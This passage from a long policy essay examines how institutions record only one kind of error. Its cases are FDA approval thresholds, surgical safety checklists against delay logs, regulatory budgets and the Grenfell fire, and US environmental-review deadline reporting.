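where $D$ is the number of deaths from the disease in a year, $N$ is the number of people living with it, and $Y$ is the years they spend ill, weighted by how disabling the illness is.

A trial produces a score, and the drug passes if its score is above a cutoff $\lambda$. A useless drug scores 0 on average and an effective one scores $d$, which rises with the size of the trial. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the best cutoff is

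$$\lambda^*=\frac d2-\frac{\ln(c_2/c_1)}{d}$$

When the two costs are equal, the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. Worse diseases have lower cutoffs. Montazerhodjat and Lo also chose the best size for each trial, since a bigger trial gives better evidence but keeps an effective drug from everyone for longer.

| Disease | Cost of rejecting a drug that works, $c_2$ | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
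|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| **Cirrhosis of the liver** | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| **Alzheimer's disease** | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| **HIV/AIDS** | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| **Diabetes** | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| **Prostate cancer** | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this calculation, the 2.5 percent standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases studied and too lax for the other five. The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

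The result doesn't support haste in general, because under the model, trials for 22 of the 25 diseases should be larger than conventional ones. A conventional trial needs 1,345 patients in each half to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug.

The answers also depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs in trials work. If 60 percent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the optimal chance of approving a useless one would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. If only 20 percent worked, the same formulas would give about 7 percent. An easier test might lower the share that work by making weaker drugs worth testing. The model also assumes that every drug has the same side effects, although a cancer drug may be far more toxic than a diabetes pill.

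The model also does not show that fear of blame made the standard too strict. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the usual thresholds to other industries, especially manufacturing. A borrowed rule of thumb explains why the standard is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for diabetes, while fear of blame explains only why it is too strict for pancreatic cancer.

### Which mistake is harder to see now?

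Patients who die waiting for drugs are more visible than they were. In October 1988, AIDS activists gathered outside the FDA's headquarters chanting "No more deaths!", according to Econlib. At a Senate hearing in 2016, the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare and fatal disease, urged the FDA to approve a drug for it (Brennan, 2016, *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues*). Senators were still raising the issue ten years later. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA’s handling of rare disease therapies criticized in Senate hearing*, reports complaints about nearly two dozen letters rejecting treatments for rare diseases.

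Some victims of delay can now be identified. Bess Stillman, a New York doctor, told New Hampshire legislators that a drug that was still unavailable might have kept her husband Jake alive to meet their daughter.

These patients had a fatal disease and a particular drug to ask for. Someone who had a stroke in 1970 had no reason to connect it with a blood-pressure drug on sale in Britain. Drugs that companies never develop account for most of the loss in Peltzman's estimate, and they have no identifiable victims.

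When a drug does reach the FDA, the company behind it knows how long the review is taking and has good reason to complain about delays. In the minimal-squawk model, officials in this situation become lenient to keep the company quiet. Approvals also bunch before deadlines, which suggests that the FDA now responds to pressure for speed as well as to fear of a bad approval.

Harm from approved drugs also varies in how easy it is to notice. The 1976 swine flu vaccine caused temporary paralysis in a small number of patients, and paralysis is unusual enough for doctors to notice. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common anyway, so no family could be sure that the drug was responsible. A drug that is safe but useless is even harder to catch, because patients get worse just as they would have without it. The story of Tommy does not include such drugs.

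People may notice a doubtful drug for other reasons. The FDA approved Aduhelm, for Alzheimer's disease, despite doubts about whether it worked. PharmTech's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under Scrutiny* describes a critical congressional investigation into the FDA's unusual collaboration with the manufacturer, Biogen, and the drug's price of $56,000 a year. Without that collaboration and price, the approval might have attracted much less attention.

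### Do two partial records make a whole one?

The FDA now regularly publishes figures on delay, and the press and Congress occasionally publicize scandals about bad drugs. The two may seem to balance each other.

But the delay figures don't count the patients the critics care about, who go without drugs they need. They measure the months the FDA takes to review an application and leave out the years of trials before it. They give a late cough medicine the same weight as a late cancer drug. The FDA can also meet its review-time goal by promptly rejecting a good drug, even though the patients who need it still go without.

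Even if the two pressures were equally strong on average, they could push officials toward the wrong decision on particular drugs. Suppose an official must decide whether to spend three more months reviewing each of two drugs, a cancer drug with side effects that doctors would spot at once and a painkiller that may cause heart attacks nobody would trace to it.

| | Cancer drug | Painkiller |
|---|---|---|
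| **Years of life lost by waiting** | 100 | 5 |
| **Years of life saved by further checks** | 20 | 50 |
| **Blame for a scandal avoided by further checks** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Blame for being late** | 1 | 1 |

In this example, reporting both delays and scandals does more harm than reporting only one of them. When both are reported, the official wrongly holds back the cancer drug and wrongly rushes the painkiller, and 125 years of life are lost. If only scandals were reported, the official would take the extra time on both drugs, and 80 years would be lost. If only delays were reported, the official would rush both, and 45 years would be lost.

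These numbers are invented, and if the two figures for scandal were swapped, the official would make the right decision on both drugs. The two records work well together only if the harms that cause scandals are also the ones most worth delaying a drug to prevent, and the Vioxx case suggests that they sometimes aren't.

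## What happens to surgical checklists when hospitals log delays but not catches?

A surgical team that checks a patient's name knows within seconds whether it matches, while a drug reviewer may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. A hospital could therefore quite easily count the errors its checks catch, but the standard surgical checklist has no place to record them. Staff tick a box to show that they did each check, and a separate log records how late the operation started.

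### Three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points.

At the "sign in", before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation, its site on the body and the patient's consent. They also ask about allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding. Just before the first cut, the whole team stops for the "time out". Everyone gives their name and role and confirms the patient, operation and site again. The surgeon describes any difficult steps, and the team checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the last hour and that the right scans are on display. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles and sponges and labelled any tissue samples.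 The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

Some checklist items can catch a definite error, such as a plan to operate on the wrong knee. Others mainly prompt discussion, and it's hard to tell afterwards what a skipped discussion would have prevented.

### What goes into the delay log

Hospitals time operations closely. *Staffing*, an article published by AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, describes a department with 21 operating rooms that counts an operation as late if the patient enters the room one minute after the scheduled time. Staff agree on the reason for the delay, a nurse enters a code for it in the patient's record, and managers review the codes every month. In 2013, 40 percent of the first operations of the day started late, by an average of nine minutes. The department estimated that these delays cost nearly $1 million, at $62 a minute.

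AORN suggests delay codes for late surgeons, anaesthetists who are busy with another patient, drips that are hard to insert and instruments that aren't ready, but not for safety checks. An orthopaedic department in Michigan used only five codes in 2019, for the surgeon, the anaesthetist, the room, the patient and the preparation before surgery. If a team there had started late because the consent form named the wrong operation, staff would probably have filed the delay under "patient" or "pre-op".

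The Michigan department recorded 131 reasons for late first operations. Staff blamed the surgeon in 74 cases (56.5 percent), preparation in 24, the room in 17, the anaesthetist in nine and the patient in seven. A nurse chose the code, so these figures may be biased, though the hospital staff who hid surgeons' lateness under "medication delay" were favouring the surgeons. Later in the day, most delays come from earlier ones. *Perioperative Fasting and the Patient Experience* reports that 168 operations at one hospital started at least an hour late, 59.5 percent of them because the previous operation had not finished.

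The checklist hardly appears in the delay log and takes very little time, which counts against the simplest explanation, that managers see it causing delays and tell staff to hurry it. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) timed the checklist in 45 operations in Copenhagen. The median times were 1.8 minutes for the sign in, 0.7 minutes for the time out and 0.7 minutes for the sign out. Patients spent a median of two hours and 41 minutes in the operating room.

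A check can cause a much longer delay when it finds a problem. In *Root causes of first-case start time delays for elective surgical procedures*, the Ethiopian study, 395 of 530 first operations started late. Late surgeons were the strongest predictor, but abnormal test results also made a late start more likely. The team may have been right to delay surgery for some of the patients with abnormal results, but a delay log would still count that time as lost.

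Careful checking might also prevent delays. OR Manager, a trade magazine, summarises a study of 591 operations, 110 of which were delayed after they had begun, usually by missing or faulty equipment. Teams had done 77.1 percent of the checklist purposefully in the delayed operations and 80.5 percent in the others. The difference is small, and disorganised teams may be worse at both. The nurses' association also reports that its department reduced late starts to 30 percent by having the whole team meet at the patient's bedside ten minutes early, and that communication improved too. In the multitask model, this is the case where speed and checking help each other.

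### Does the checklist help patients?

Staff skip parts of the checklist, which matters mainly if the checklist helps patients. The main evidence that it does came from *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), which studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they adopted it. Deaths and complications both fell by more than a third, and thousands of hospitals took up the checklist.

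Ontario then provided a much larger test, because its government began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial in which Norwegian researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties one after another, in an order drawn by lot.

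| Study | Setting | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Haynes and colleagues** | 8 hospitals, 7,688 patients | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| **Urbach and colleagues** | 101 hospitals, 215,711 operations | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| **Haugen and colleagues** | 2 hospitals, 4,475 operations | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

The eight-country study had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved at the same time would have made the checklist look more effective. Each hospital also had a local project leader and a full-time data collector. Staff carried out all six basic safety steps for 34.2 percent of patients before the checklist and 56.7 percent afterwards. Care improved, but staff still missed at least one step for over 40 percent of patients. The researchers began collecting the second set of data in the first week of using the checklist, so we can't tell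 from the study whether the improvement lasted.

In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant. The change in the odds of death could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 20 percent to a rise of 3 percent. That range excludes anything like the near-halving in the first study, but it includes smaller reductions that would still save many lives. Complications among children in Ontario didn't change either. Urbach's team relied on administrative records, which may miss complications that a full-time data collector would notice.

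The Norwegian trial has the best design of the three, but it isn't conclusive. The figure of 11.5 percent covers only operations in which staff used all three parts of the checklist. Across all operations after the checklist was introduced, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. Orthopaedic operations also rose from a third of the total to more than half, because the specialties started using the checklist at different times. The fall in complications remained after adjustment for this and for the patients' health. The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance.

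Reviews haven't settled whether checklists make surgery safer. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the U.S. government, describes a 2016 review of 25 studies that found fewer complications in poorer settings but no clear benefit in developed countries. In the eight-country study, however, complications also fell in the richer countries, from 10.3 to 7.1 percent. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies, including the Ontario one. Nearly all reported fewer deaths, but none was a randomised trial.

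At $62 a minute, a three-minute checklist costs roughly $200 an operation. If it prevents one death in every 143 operations, as the first study suggested, the cost is less than $30,000 for each death averted. If the small fall in Ontario was real and due to the checklist, the cost rises to about $330,000. Many health systems would pay either amount. But if the true effect in a well-run hospital is zero, the three minutes are wasted and a manager is right to cut them.

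### What staff tick and what they say

Unlike a delay log, Ontario's reporting rule asked hospitals to show that they were using the checklist. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 percent of operations. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, argued in an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* that such figures were implausible, and overreporting might explain why patients did no better.

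The Copenhagen recordings show that a checklist form can differ greatly from what staff actually did. The hospital had extended its checklist to 28 items, which a nurse ticks off on a computer screen. Møller and colleagues watched video with sound and counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time.

| Part of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items spoken on the video |
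|---|---|---|
| **Sign in** | 80% | 40% |
| **Time out** | 95% | 47% |
| **Sign out** | 92% | 57% |
| **All three** | 89% | 47% |

In an average operation, the nurse ticked about 25 items and the team said about 13 aloud. Nine of the 45 operations had no sign out, but the records showed a sign out in 93 percent of operations, so at least six patients had a record of a sign out that never took place. During the pauses that did happen, about three quarters of the people in the room stopped what they were doing.

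Leaving some items unsaid may have done no harm. An anaesthetist can see that the oxygen monitor is working without announcing it. Omitting the items meant to start a conversation is worse, because a surgeon who hasn't mentioned the risk of bleeding hasn't warned anybody. The study covered a single operating room, and everyone in it had agreed to be filmed. If being filmed affected them, it probably made them more careful.

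*Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* describes checklist use that was close to paperwork. Observers found that staff mostly did the sign in after the time out, when the patient was already under anaesthetic. A nursing assistant usually handed the form to the nurse anaesthetist, who filled it in without the rest of the team.

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists. Several said that colleagues marked the checklist complete when it wasn't. One surgeon explained that nurses do this because otherwise "the manager will say how come this case went ahead". Only 22 of the 607 doctors invited took part, and people who agree to such an interview may have stronger views than most. Still, the surgeon's explanation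 fits the multitask model well, in that staff produce ticks because managers can count them more easily than conversations.

Reporting on a safety procedure may not protect it. Ontario's rule was meant to encourage checking, but it also gave hospitals a reason to report a high completion rate whether or not staff did the checks.

A gap between the items a team ticks and the items it says aloud doesn't prove that checklist use has eroded, because a team that says half the items today may never have said more. Changing the list isn't necessarily erosion either. Some small Canadian hospitals dropped the team introductions, which may be sensible where everyone already knows each other.

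Most research can't answer this question because it doesn't examine what teams do with the checklist. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies, and only 38 percent described how staff completed the checklist. Those that did found clearer benefits for communication and teamwork than for patients. When a study doesn't describe use, a finding of no benefit may mean that the checklist doesn't work or that staff weren't really using it.

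### Are teams skipping items because they're late?

A delay log could still weaken the checklist indirectly, if staff who are running late rush the checks to catch up. The nurses' association warns that a late first operation can make people feel rushed and pressured to take shortcuts for the rest of the day. The same would follow from Rasmussen's account of drift under workload pressure. But few studies have compared how late a team was running with how much of the checklist it completed. Most of the evidence comes from asking staff what gets in the way of completing it.

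*The surgical safety checklist* surveyed gynaecological teams about obstacles to the time out. Nurses and anaesthetists gave their highest rating to a surgeon who is eager to start, while gynaecologists chose "Too many operations to check". Some of the Canadian staff said that the checklist delayed the start of surgery and that quick changeovers between patients made it harder to do properly. These answers don't show that the eager surgeons were worried about a delay code, since they may have wanted to get home or to help an anxious patient.

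Many staff also doubt that the checklist is useful. *Safe surgery checklist*, by Pereira, da Cruz and colleagues, pooled results from 43 studies and found that 22 percent of staff considered it a waste of time, while 44 percent reported resistance to it or disbelief in its benefits. The figures varied widely between studies. A surgeon who has read the Ontario results has some reason to doubt the checklist, and would probably hurry through the time out even if nobody logged delays.

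Safety is also an argument for tracking delays. Pasquer, Cordier and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of a surgeon’s exposure to operating room turnover delays*, followed 8,844 planned operations by 45 surgeons in Lyon. After adjusting for risk, they found major complications or other serious events in 12.1 percent of operations when the surgeon had started more than an hour late or waited more than an hour between patients, and in 8.9 percent otherwise. They suggest that waiting makes surgeons irritable and stressed. If so, managers who reduce delays protect patients, and delay figures give some information about safety as well as cost.

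But the Lyon team measured waiting from the end of one operation to the first cut of the next, which includes the anaesthetic, the preparation and two of the three checklist pauses. Patients who are harder to prepare wait longer and are more likely to do badly anyway. The adjustment for risk should remove some of this effect, though perhaps not all. The total wait also doesn't distinguish time saved by finding a cleaner sooner from time saved by skipping the time out.

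The Copenhagen recordings carry timestamps, so researchers could use similar recordings to see whether teams skip more checklist items when they are running late. To test whether logging delays makes teams skip more items, they would also need to compare hospitals that log delays with similar hospitals that don't.

### A box for what the checklist caught

Dutch researchers designed a checklist that does record catches. The Surgical Patient Safety System, or SURPASS, follows a patient from admission to discharge, with separate lists for the ward, the operating room and the recovery area. Users mark each item "not applicable", "yes" or "intercepted by checklist". The last option means that using the list revealed something wrong or missing.

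Two academic hospitals and four teaching hospitals in the Netherlands adopted the SURPASS surgical checklist and entered their early forms, about a thousand from each hospital, in a shared database. The 6,313 forms recorded 6,312 catches (errors intercepted by the checklist), almost exactly one per patient. If the catches had been spread at random, about 63 percent of forms would have had at least one, but only 2,562 (40.6 percent) did, and those averaged about two and a half each. Some patients may have had much more disorganised care than others, or some staff may have been more willing to record catches.

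Most of the catches came before or after the operation, even after the Dutch researchers allowed for the number of items in each part and how fully staff completed them. The WHO checklist covers only the time in the operating room. The researchers couldn't tell how many of these problems a list for that room alone would have caught.

That uncertainty is one reason why an intercepted incident isn't yet an averted harm. If a ward nurse notices that nobody has marked the surgical site, the surgeon might still have noticed later. And if nobody had noticed, the surgeon might have operated on the correct side anyway. To get from interceptions to averted harms, we need two more numbers:

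$$H = N \times u \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of interceptions, $u$ is the share that nobody else would have caught, and $h$ is the share of those that would have hurt the patient. The form records only $N$. If $u$ is a half and $h$ is a fifth, the 6,312 interceptions averted about 630 harms. If $u$ is a fifth and $h$ is a twentieth, they averted about 63.

Patient outcomes offer a rough check on these guesses. According to *Safety in the operating room during orthopedic trauma surgery*, complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients after hospitals introduced SURPASS, and in-hospital deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. SURPASS recorded about 100 catches per 100 patients. If it caused the whole fall in complications, it prevented about 11 per 100 patients, or roughly one for every nine or ten catches. The catch and complication figures may not cover the same patients, and the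 fall in complications may have had other causes.

Counting catches can also miss some of the benefit. A doctor who knows that a nurse will ask for the consent form may get it signed in advance, leaving nothing to catch.

### Would staff keep checking if they saw the catches?

Recording the problems a checklist catches might help keep it in use by showing sceptical staff what it does. There is very little evidence on this, because researchers have mostly tried giving staff feedback on how well they complete the form.

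Storesund, Haugen and colleagues added the SURPASS lists for before and after surgery to the WHO checklist in one Norwegian hospital (*Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, 2020). They trained staff, appointed local champions and sent managers regular reports on completion. Even so, staff fully completed all five lists for before surgery in only 5.6 percent of operations, and all three lists for after surgery in 6.6 percent.

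Complications rose from 14.7 to 16.5 percent of operations. They were also rising in units that didn't use SURPASS, and the mix of patients had changed, with neurosurgery growing from 16 to 37 percent of the total. After adjusting for these and other differences, Storesund's team found that the odds of a complication were 27 percent lower with the new lists, with a plausible range of 2 to 46 percent lower. If the adjustment is right, the lists probably helped, but the benefit may be tiny.

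After the extra lists were introduced, the share of operations in which staff fully completed the WHO checklist fell from 73.1 to 66.2 percent. The change in patients could explain this, but staff may also have had less patience for the old form once they had eight new ones. Adding a log of catches to a busy ward could also make staff less likely to complete the checklist.

*A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* (Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a Swiss project in which colleagues watched one another use the checklist and gave immediate feedback. Ticking boxes without doing the checks should be harder with an observer in the room. But the feedback is still about how people used the list, and a surgeon who thinks the list is pointless could follow it perfectly without changing their mind.

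A better test would give some departments a monthly summary of what their checks had caught and others only their completion rates, then record both groups to see who was still speaking the items aloud a year later. Some staff would welcome the information. One surgeon interviewed by Gagliardi and colleagues, at an Ontario teaching hospital that had used the checklist for more than a year, wanted "ongoing data demonstrating its impact on patient care".

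## What happened when governments counted only the cost of rules?

Governments have applied the same kind of accounting as a hospital's delay log to national rules. The United States has capped the total cost of new rules, made agencies explain late reviews to the legislature, and put a monetary value on a rule's cost to companies but not on the health it protects. Britain also capped costs, starting in 2011.

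### A budget for rules

Supporters of regulatory budgets reasonably complain that no budget limits the costs a ministry can impose on others. A ministry must pay for a new road from its own budget, but if it orders every landlord to fit new alarms, the landlords pay. Old rules also pile up because officials get little credit for checking whether a 20-year-old rule still does any good. A regulatory budget caps the total cost of rules, so anyone who wants a new rule has to find old ones to remove.

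Britain adopted a "one-in, one-out" policy in January 2011. A department could bring in a rule that cost businesses £10 million a year only if it saved them £10 million a year elsewhere. The government later moved to one-in, two-out and, by 2016, to one-in, three-out, under which departments had to save businesses £3 for every £1 of new cost. The policy counted a rule's direct cost to business, minus any direct saving to business. Departments still had to assess a rule's wider effects, but benefits such as preventing fires did not offset its cost under the policy.

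In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 13771 of January 2017 told agencies to pick at least two old rules to repeal for each new one, and limited the net cost of that year's new rules to zero. President Biden revoked it in 2021. Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025, raised the number to ten and set the limit for the year well below zero. It also counts guidance documents as rules. The American ratio applies to the number of rules, whereas the British one applied to money, so the ten old rules together only have to cover the cost of the new one. Agencies must still estimate the benefits of important rules under a 1993 order, but those benefits don't count towards the cost limit.

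Ordinary budgets also list only costs. A health ministry's budget, for example, shows what hospitals cost and leaves out the patients they cure. But whoever sets that budget can consider what more money would buy, whereas a limit of zero on added regulatory costs stays the same however many lives the next rule would save.

The British government openly wanted to change how officials behaved. Na’eem (2026), in *Passive Subjects or Custodians of the Free Market?*, quotes a 2011 government paper that gave the "main point" as making departments "hesitate to regulate". Even without an incentive model, it is easy to predict that such a policy will discourage new rules, but it is harder to tell whether it will discourage useless rules more than useful ones.

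### One good rule and three old ones

Suppose a new fire-safety rule would cost builders £10 million a year and prevent deaths, injuries and damage valued at £100 million. The department has three old rules it could repeal, A, B and C. Each costs businesses £10 million a year, but their benefits differ greatly.

| Change | Benefit of the rule to the public | Effect of the change on everyone | Entry in the ledger |
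|---|---|---|---|
| **Bring in the new rule** | £100m | £90m gain | £10m cost |
| **Repeal A** | £2m | £8m gain | £10m saving |
| **Repeal B** | £40m | £30m loss | £10m saving |
| **Repeal C** | £110m | £100m loss | £10m saving |

The new rule counts as a £10 million cost, just as it would if it prevented no fires, and the three repeals look identical.

Under one-in, one-out, a sensible department would bring in the new rule and repeal A, and the country would gain £98 million a year, compared with £90 million from the new rule alone. Without the budget, A might have stayed in force forever. Under one-in, two-out, the department must also repeal B, and the gain falls to £68 million. Under one-in, three-out, it must repeal all three, and the country loses £32 million a year while the ledger shows a saving of £20 million. A department that foresaw this would do better to drop the new rule,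 even though that means giving up its £90 million gain.

The budget therefore works well as long as there are bad rules left to remove and officials can identify them. If they repealed C first, perhaps because the people it protected were the least likely to complain, the country would lose £10 million even under one-in, one-out.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of social housing in west London, killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the outside with panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Three chapters of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, cover how the government department responsible for building regulations responded to an earlier fire, what it did from 2013 to 2017 and what warnings it received about cladding.

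In 2009, a fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people, and the inquest called for change. According to The Independent's *Deregulation drive meant safety concerns ‘ignored’ before Grenfell*, the Grenfell Inquiry found that the government's deregulatory agenda then dominated the department's thinking so much that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". Inside Housing's *Complacent government well aware of cladding risks before Grenfell fire* reports the Inquiry's view that the government was well aware of the risk to tall buildings by 2016.

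Lord Pickles, who headed the department until 2015, told the Inquiry that the campaign against red tape had not covered building regulations. The Inquiry rejected this because both his officials and documents from the time contradicted him. He also said that civil servants had "got themselves into a whirl" and produced a parody of what ministers wanted. In February 2025 the housing secretary accepted in Parliament that the department had failed to act on known risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

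If the rules did count towards the budget, it would have recorded stricter guidance on cladding as a cost to builders and unchanged guidance as no cost. But that doesn't show that the budget stopped officials from tightening the guidance. Na'eem objects that the Inquiry blames both the one-in, one-out policy and the Red Tape Challenge (a review of 6,500 existing regulations) without making clear how either led officials to do what they did.

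This objection deserves to be taken seriously, because the department might have failed to prevent the fire even without a regulatory budget. The Inquiry describes about 30 years of missed warnings, and Britain had no regulatory budget for most of that time. Officials could have warned the construction industry, or published answers to common questions about the rules, without making new regulations. The companies that made the cladding and insulation were dishonest, and many other organisations failed.

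In Na'eem's own explanation, the budget was one signal among many. Drawing on the testimony, emails and letters that the Inquiry collected, Na'eem argues that officials learned from silence and delay that nobody above them wanted to hear about safety. In letters, the prime minister told ministers that cutting regulation was "not a polite request", and the head of the civil service asked the top official in each department to make it a "high personal priority". One official told the Inquiry that his job had made him "an enemy of enterprise" in the prime minister's eyes. But Na'eem also argues that officials had the standing to press ministers about the danger, and that several instead saw themselves as protecting the market from needless complaints.

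This fits Prat's model, in which people do whatever their superiors take as a sign of ability. But the witnesses had a great deal to lose, and officials had reason to blame pressure from ministers, who had reason to blame them in turn. The letters are better evidence because they predate the fire. They show that the pressure existed, though not what the department would have done without it.

It also isn't obvious that this was erosion, since nobody shortened a check or skipped a test because of the budget. The department left its guidance largely unchanged while builders put combustible panels on more and more towers, so the guidance protected fewer people each year. A ledger of changes to the rules can't show a danger that grows while the rules don't change. By May 2025, according to Na'eem, England had 5,031 high-rise buildings with unsafe cladding.

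### Explaining late environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires U.S. federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. Since June 2023, agencies have also had to explain to Congress each year why any reviews missed their deadlines, which are one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement. The FDA must similarly justify the review goals it misses.

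Just before the first reporting year ended in June 2024, the head of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) advised agencies to start the clock on 3 June 2023 for any review already under way, and to extend deadlines they couldn't meet (Mallory, 2024, *Reports to Congress on Deadlines under the National Environmental Policy Act*). The law allows extensions, provided that the agency takes only as much extra time as it needs.

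In June 2025 CEQ sent Congress a combined report for the first two years. Agencies had missed the deadline for 153 assessments and two impact statements. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building in rivers and wetlands, accounted for 85 of the assessments, and the Forest Service for 22.

These figures don't show how often agencies were late, because the report doesn't give the number of reviews that finished on time. Agencies also sent their figures to CEQ voluntarily, and CEQ told them they need not reply if they had missed no deadlines. The Interior Department, which manages most federal land, has no entry. It may have missed no deadlines, or it may not have replied. The figure for impact statements is probably low because of timing. If agencies followed Mallory's advice, the two-year limit for their oldest reviews ran out on the last day the report covers, so hardly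 any could have been late.

Some of the explanations for delays describe plain inefficiency. An assessment for a building at Fort Meade, Maryland, sat in a legal office for months waiting for a signature. In more than a dozen cases, the Corps gave the same sentence, saying that its delay "potentially included such factors as large workload" and reviews by other staff. Congress can learn almost nothing from that about what went wrong.

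Other entries describe problems that reviewers found. At Beale Air Force Base in California, they discovered wetlands that were missing from the maps. In Oklahoma, the Air Force needed more time to plan a training route that avoided the site of the Sand Creek Massacre, where American soldiers killed Cheyenne and Arapaho people in 1864. In Florida, designers were changing the plans for a water storage basin to offset harm to endangered species, and the Corps refused a permit to dredge at a boatyard after consulting the Fish and Wildlife Service. These entries are the closest thing in the report to a record of averted harm, but they appear only because each one delayed a review. Congress would not have heard about the wetlands at Beale if the Air Force had found them in the first month and finished the review on time.

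The list shows the harm from delay just as poorly. Some of the late projects were meant to protect people or nature, including a restoration of part of the Cuyahoga River in Ohio, a stretch of flood levee in Louisiana and a 200-megawatt solar farm. If a storm flooded homes behind the unfinished levee, the report would still give only the dates. Supporters of faster reviews could fairly say that the report also leaves out the most important cost of delay.

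We can't tell from the list whether the deadlines made reviewers less careful, but the dates suggest that agencies also responded by moving the deadlines. The Corps extended several deadlines after missing them. For example, it moved the deadline for a sand mine on the Mississippi from December 2024 to the end of 2026. An agency that extends a deadline before missing it has nothing to explain, so a shorter list next year might mean only that agencies had learned to ask for extensions. That would make the figures useless for judging speed, but it wouldn't weaken the reviews. Researchers would have to compare the contents of reviews to find out whether they were getting weaker, for example by counting how often reviews changed a project before and after 2023.

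In August 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Publications and Reports* listed no other combined report on missed deadlines. It listed several studies of how long impact statements take, one of how many pages they have, and a set of surveys of lawsuits. It also listed *NEPA Success Stories*, a booklet published for the law's fortieth anniversary. No law requires the agency to publish another such booklet, and a collection of successes would be one-sided toward the law's benefits.

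### Counting pages and lawsuits

The *Studying NEPA's Impact on Projects Act* (H.R. 573), which the House of Representatives passed on 9 December 2025, would make most of those occasional studies annual. The House-passed text (Bill Sponsor, 2025) would require agencies to report the average and median page counts of their impact statements over five years, what the statements cost in staff hours and contractors, and how long each stage took, using ten years of data. Agencies would also list every lawsuit under NEPA, who brought it and how it ended.

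The final text has no measure of benefit. Agencies wouldn't have to report how often a review led to a safer design, or what damage a project did after passing review. The closest measure is the outcome of lawsuits, since a court that sets a decision aside may have found a real gap in the review. But an agency that wants to lose fewer cases will probably write longer documents and spend more time on them, and both would count against it in the same report.

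The case for the bill is that Congress needs to know about delays before it can fix them. MacGregor (2025), in *Legislative Hearing on 3 Bills*, a briefing for Republican members of the House committee, says that regular reports would reveal "unnecessary bottlenecks" and show whether the 2023 deadlines are working. The briefing cites older figures showing that impact statements took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, and that a quarter took more than six. In 1981 the White House had expected them to take a year or less. Statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 575 pages, although guidance said that even unusually complex ones should normally stay under 300.

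Those numbers are a good reason to look for waste, but they can't show where it is. A page count doesn't show whether the last 200 pages contain an important warning or repeat the first 200, and agencies under pressure to cut pages might drop either. The bill also counts citations and appendices separately from the main text, so an agency could make a statement look shorter by moving material into an appendix.

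H.R. 573 hasn't become law. It went to a Senate committee the day after the House vote, and the committee had taken no further action by June 2026 (Congress Docket, 2025). Congress has meanwhile continued to push for faster permitting. On 1 December 2026 the House voted 249 to 176 to give final approval to a much wider permitting bill, which sets one-year and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026). The bill was still awaiting the president's signature two days later (Sweeney, *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

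### The price of cleaner air

The accounting for environmental reviews never included benefits. EPA did count benefits for its air pollution rules until January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing fine particles (soot) and ozone. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) describes this as the end of a longstanding practice. EPA's main reason, as we saw, was that the estimates gave a false sense of precision.

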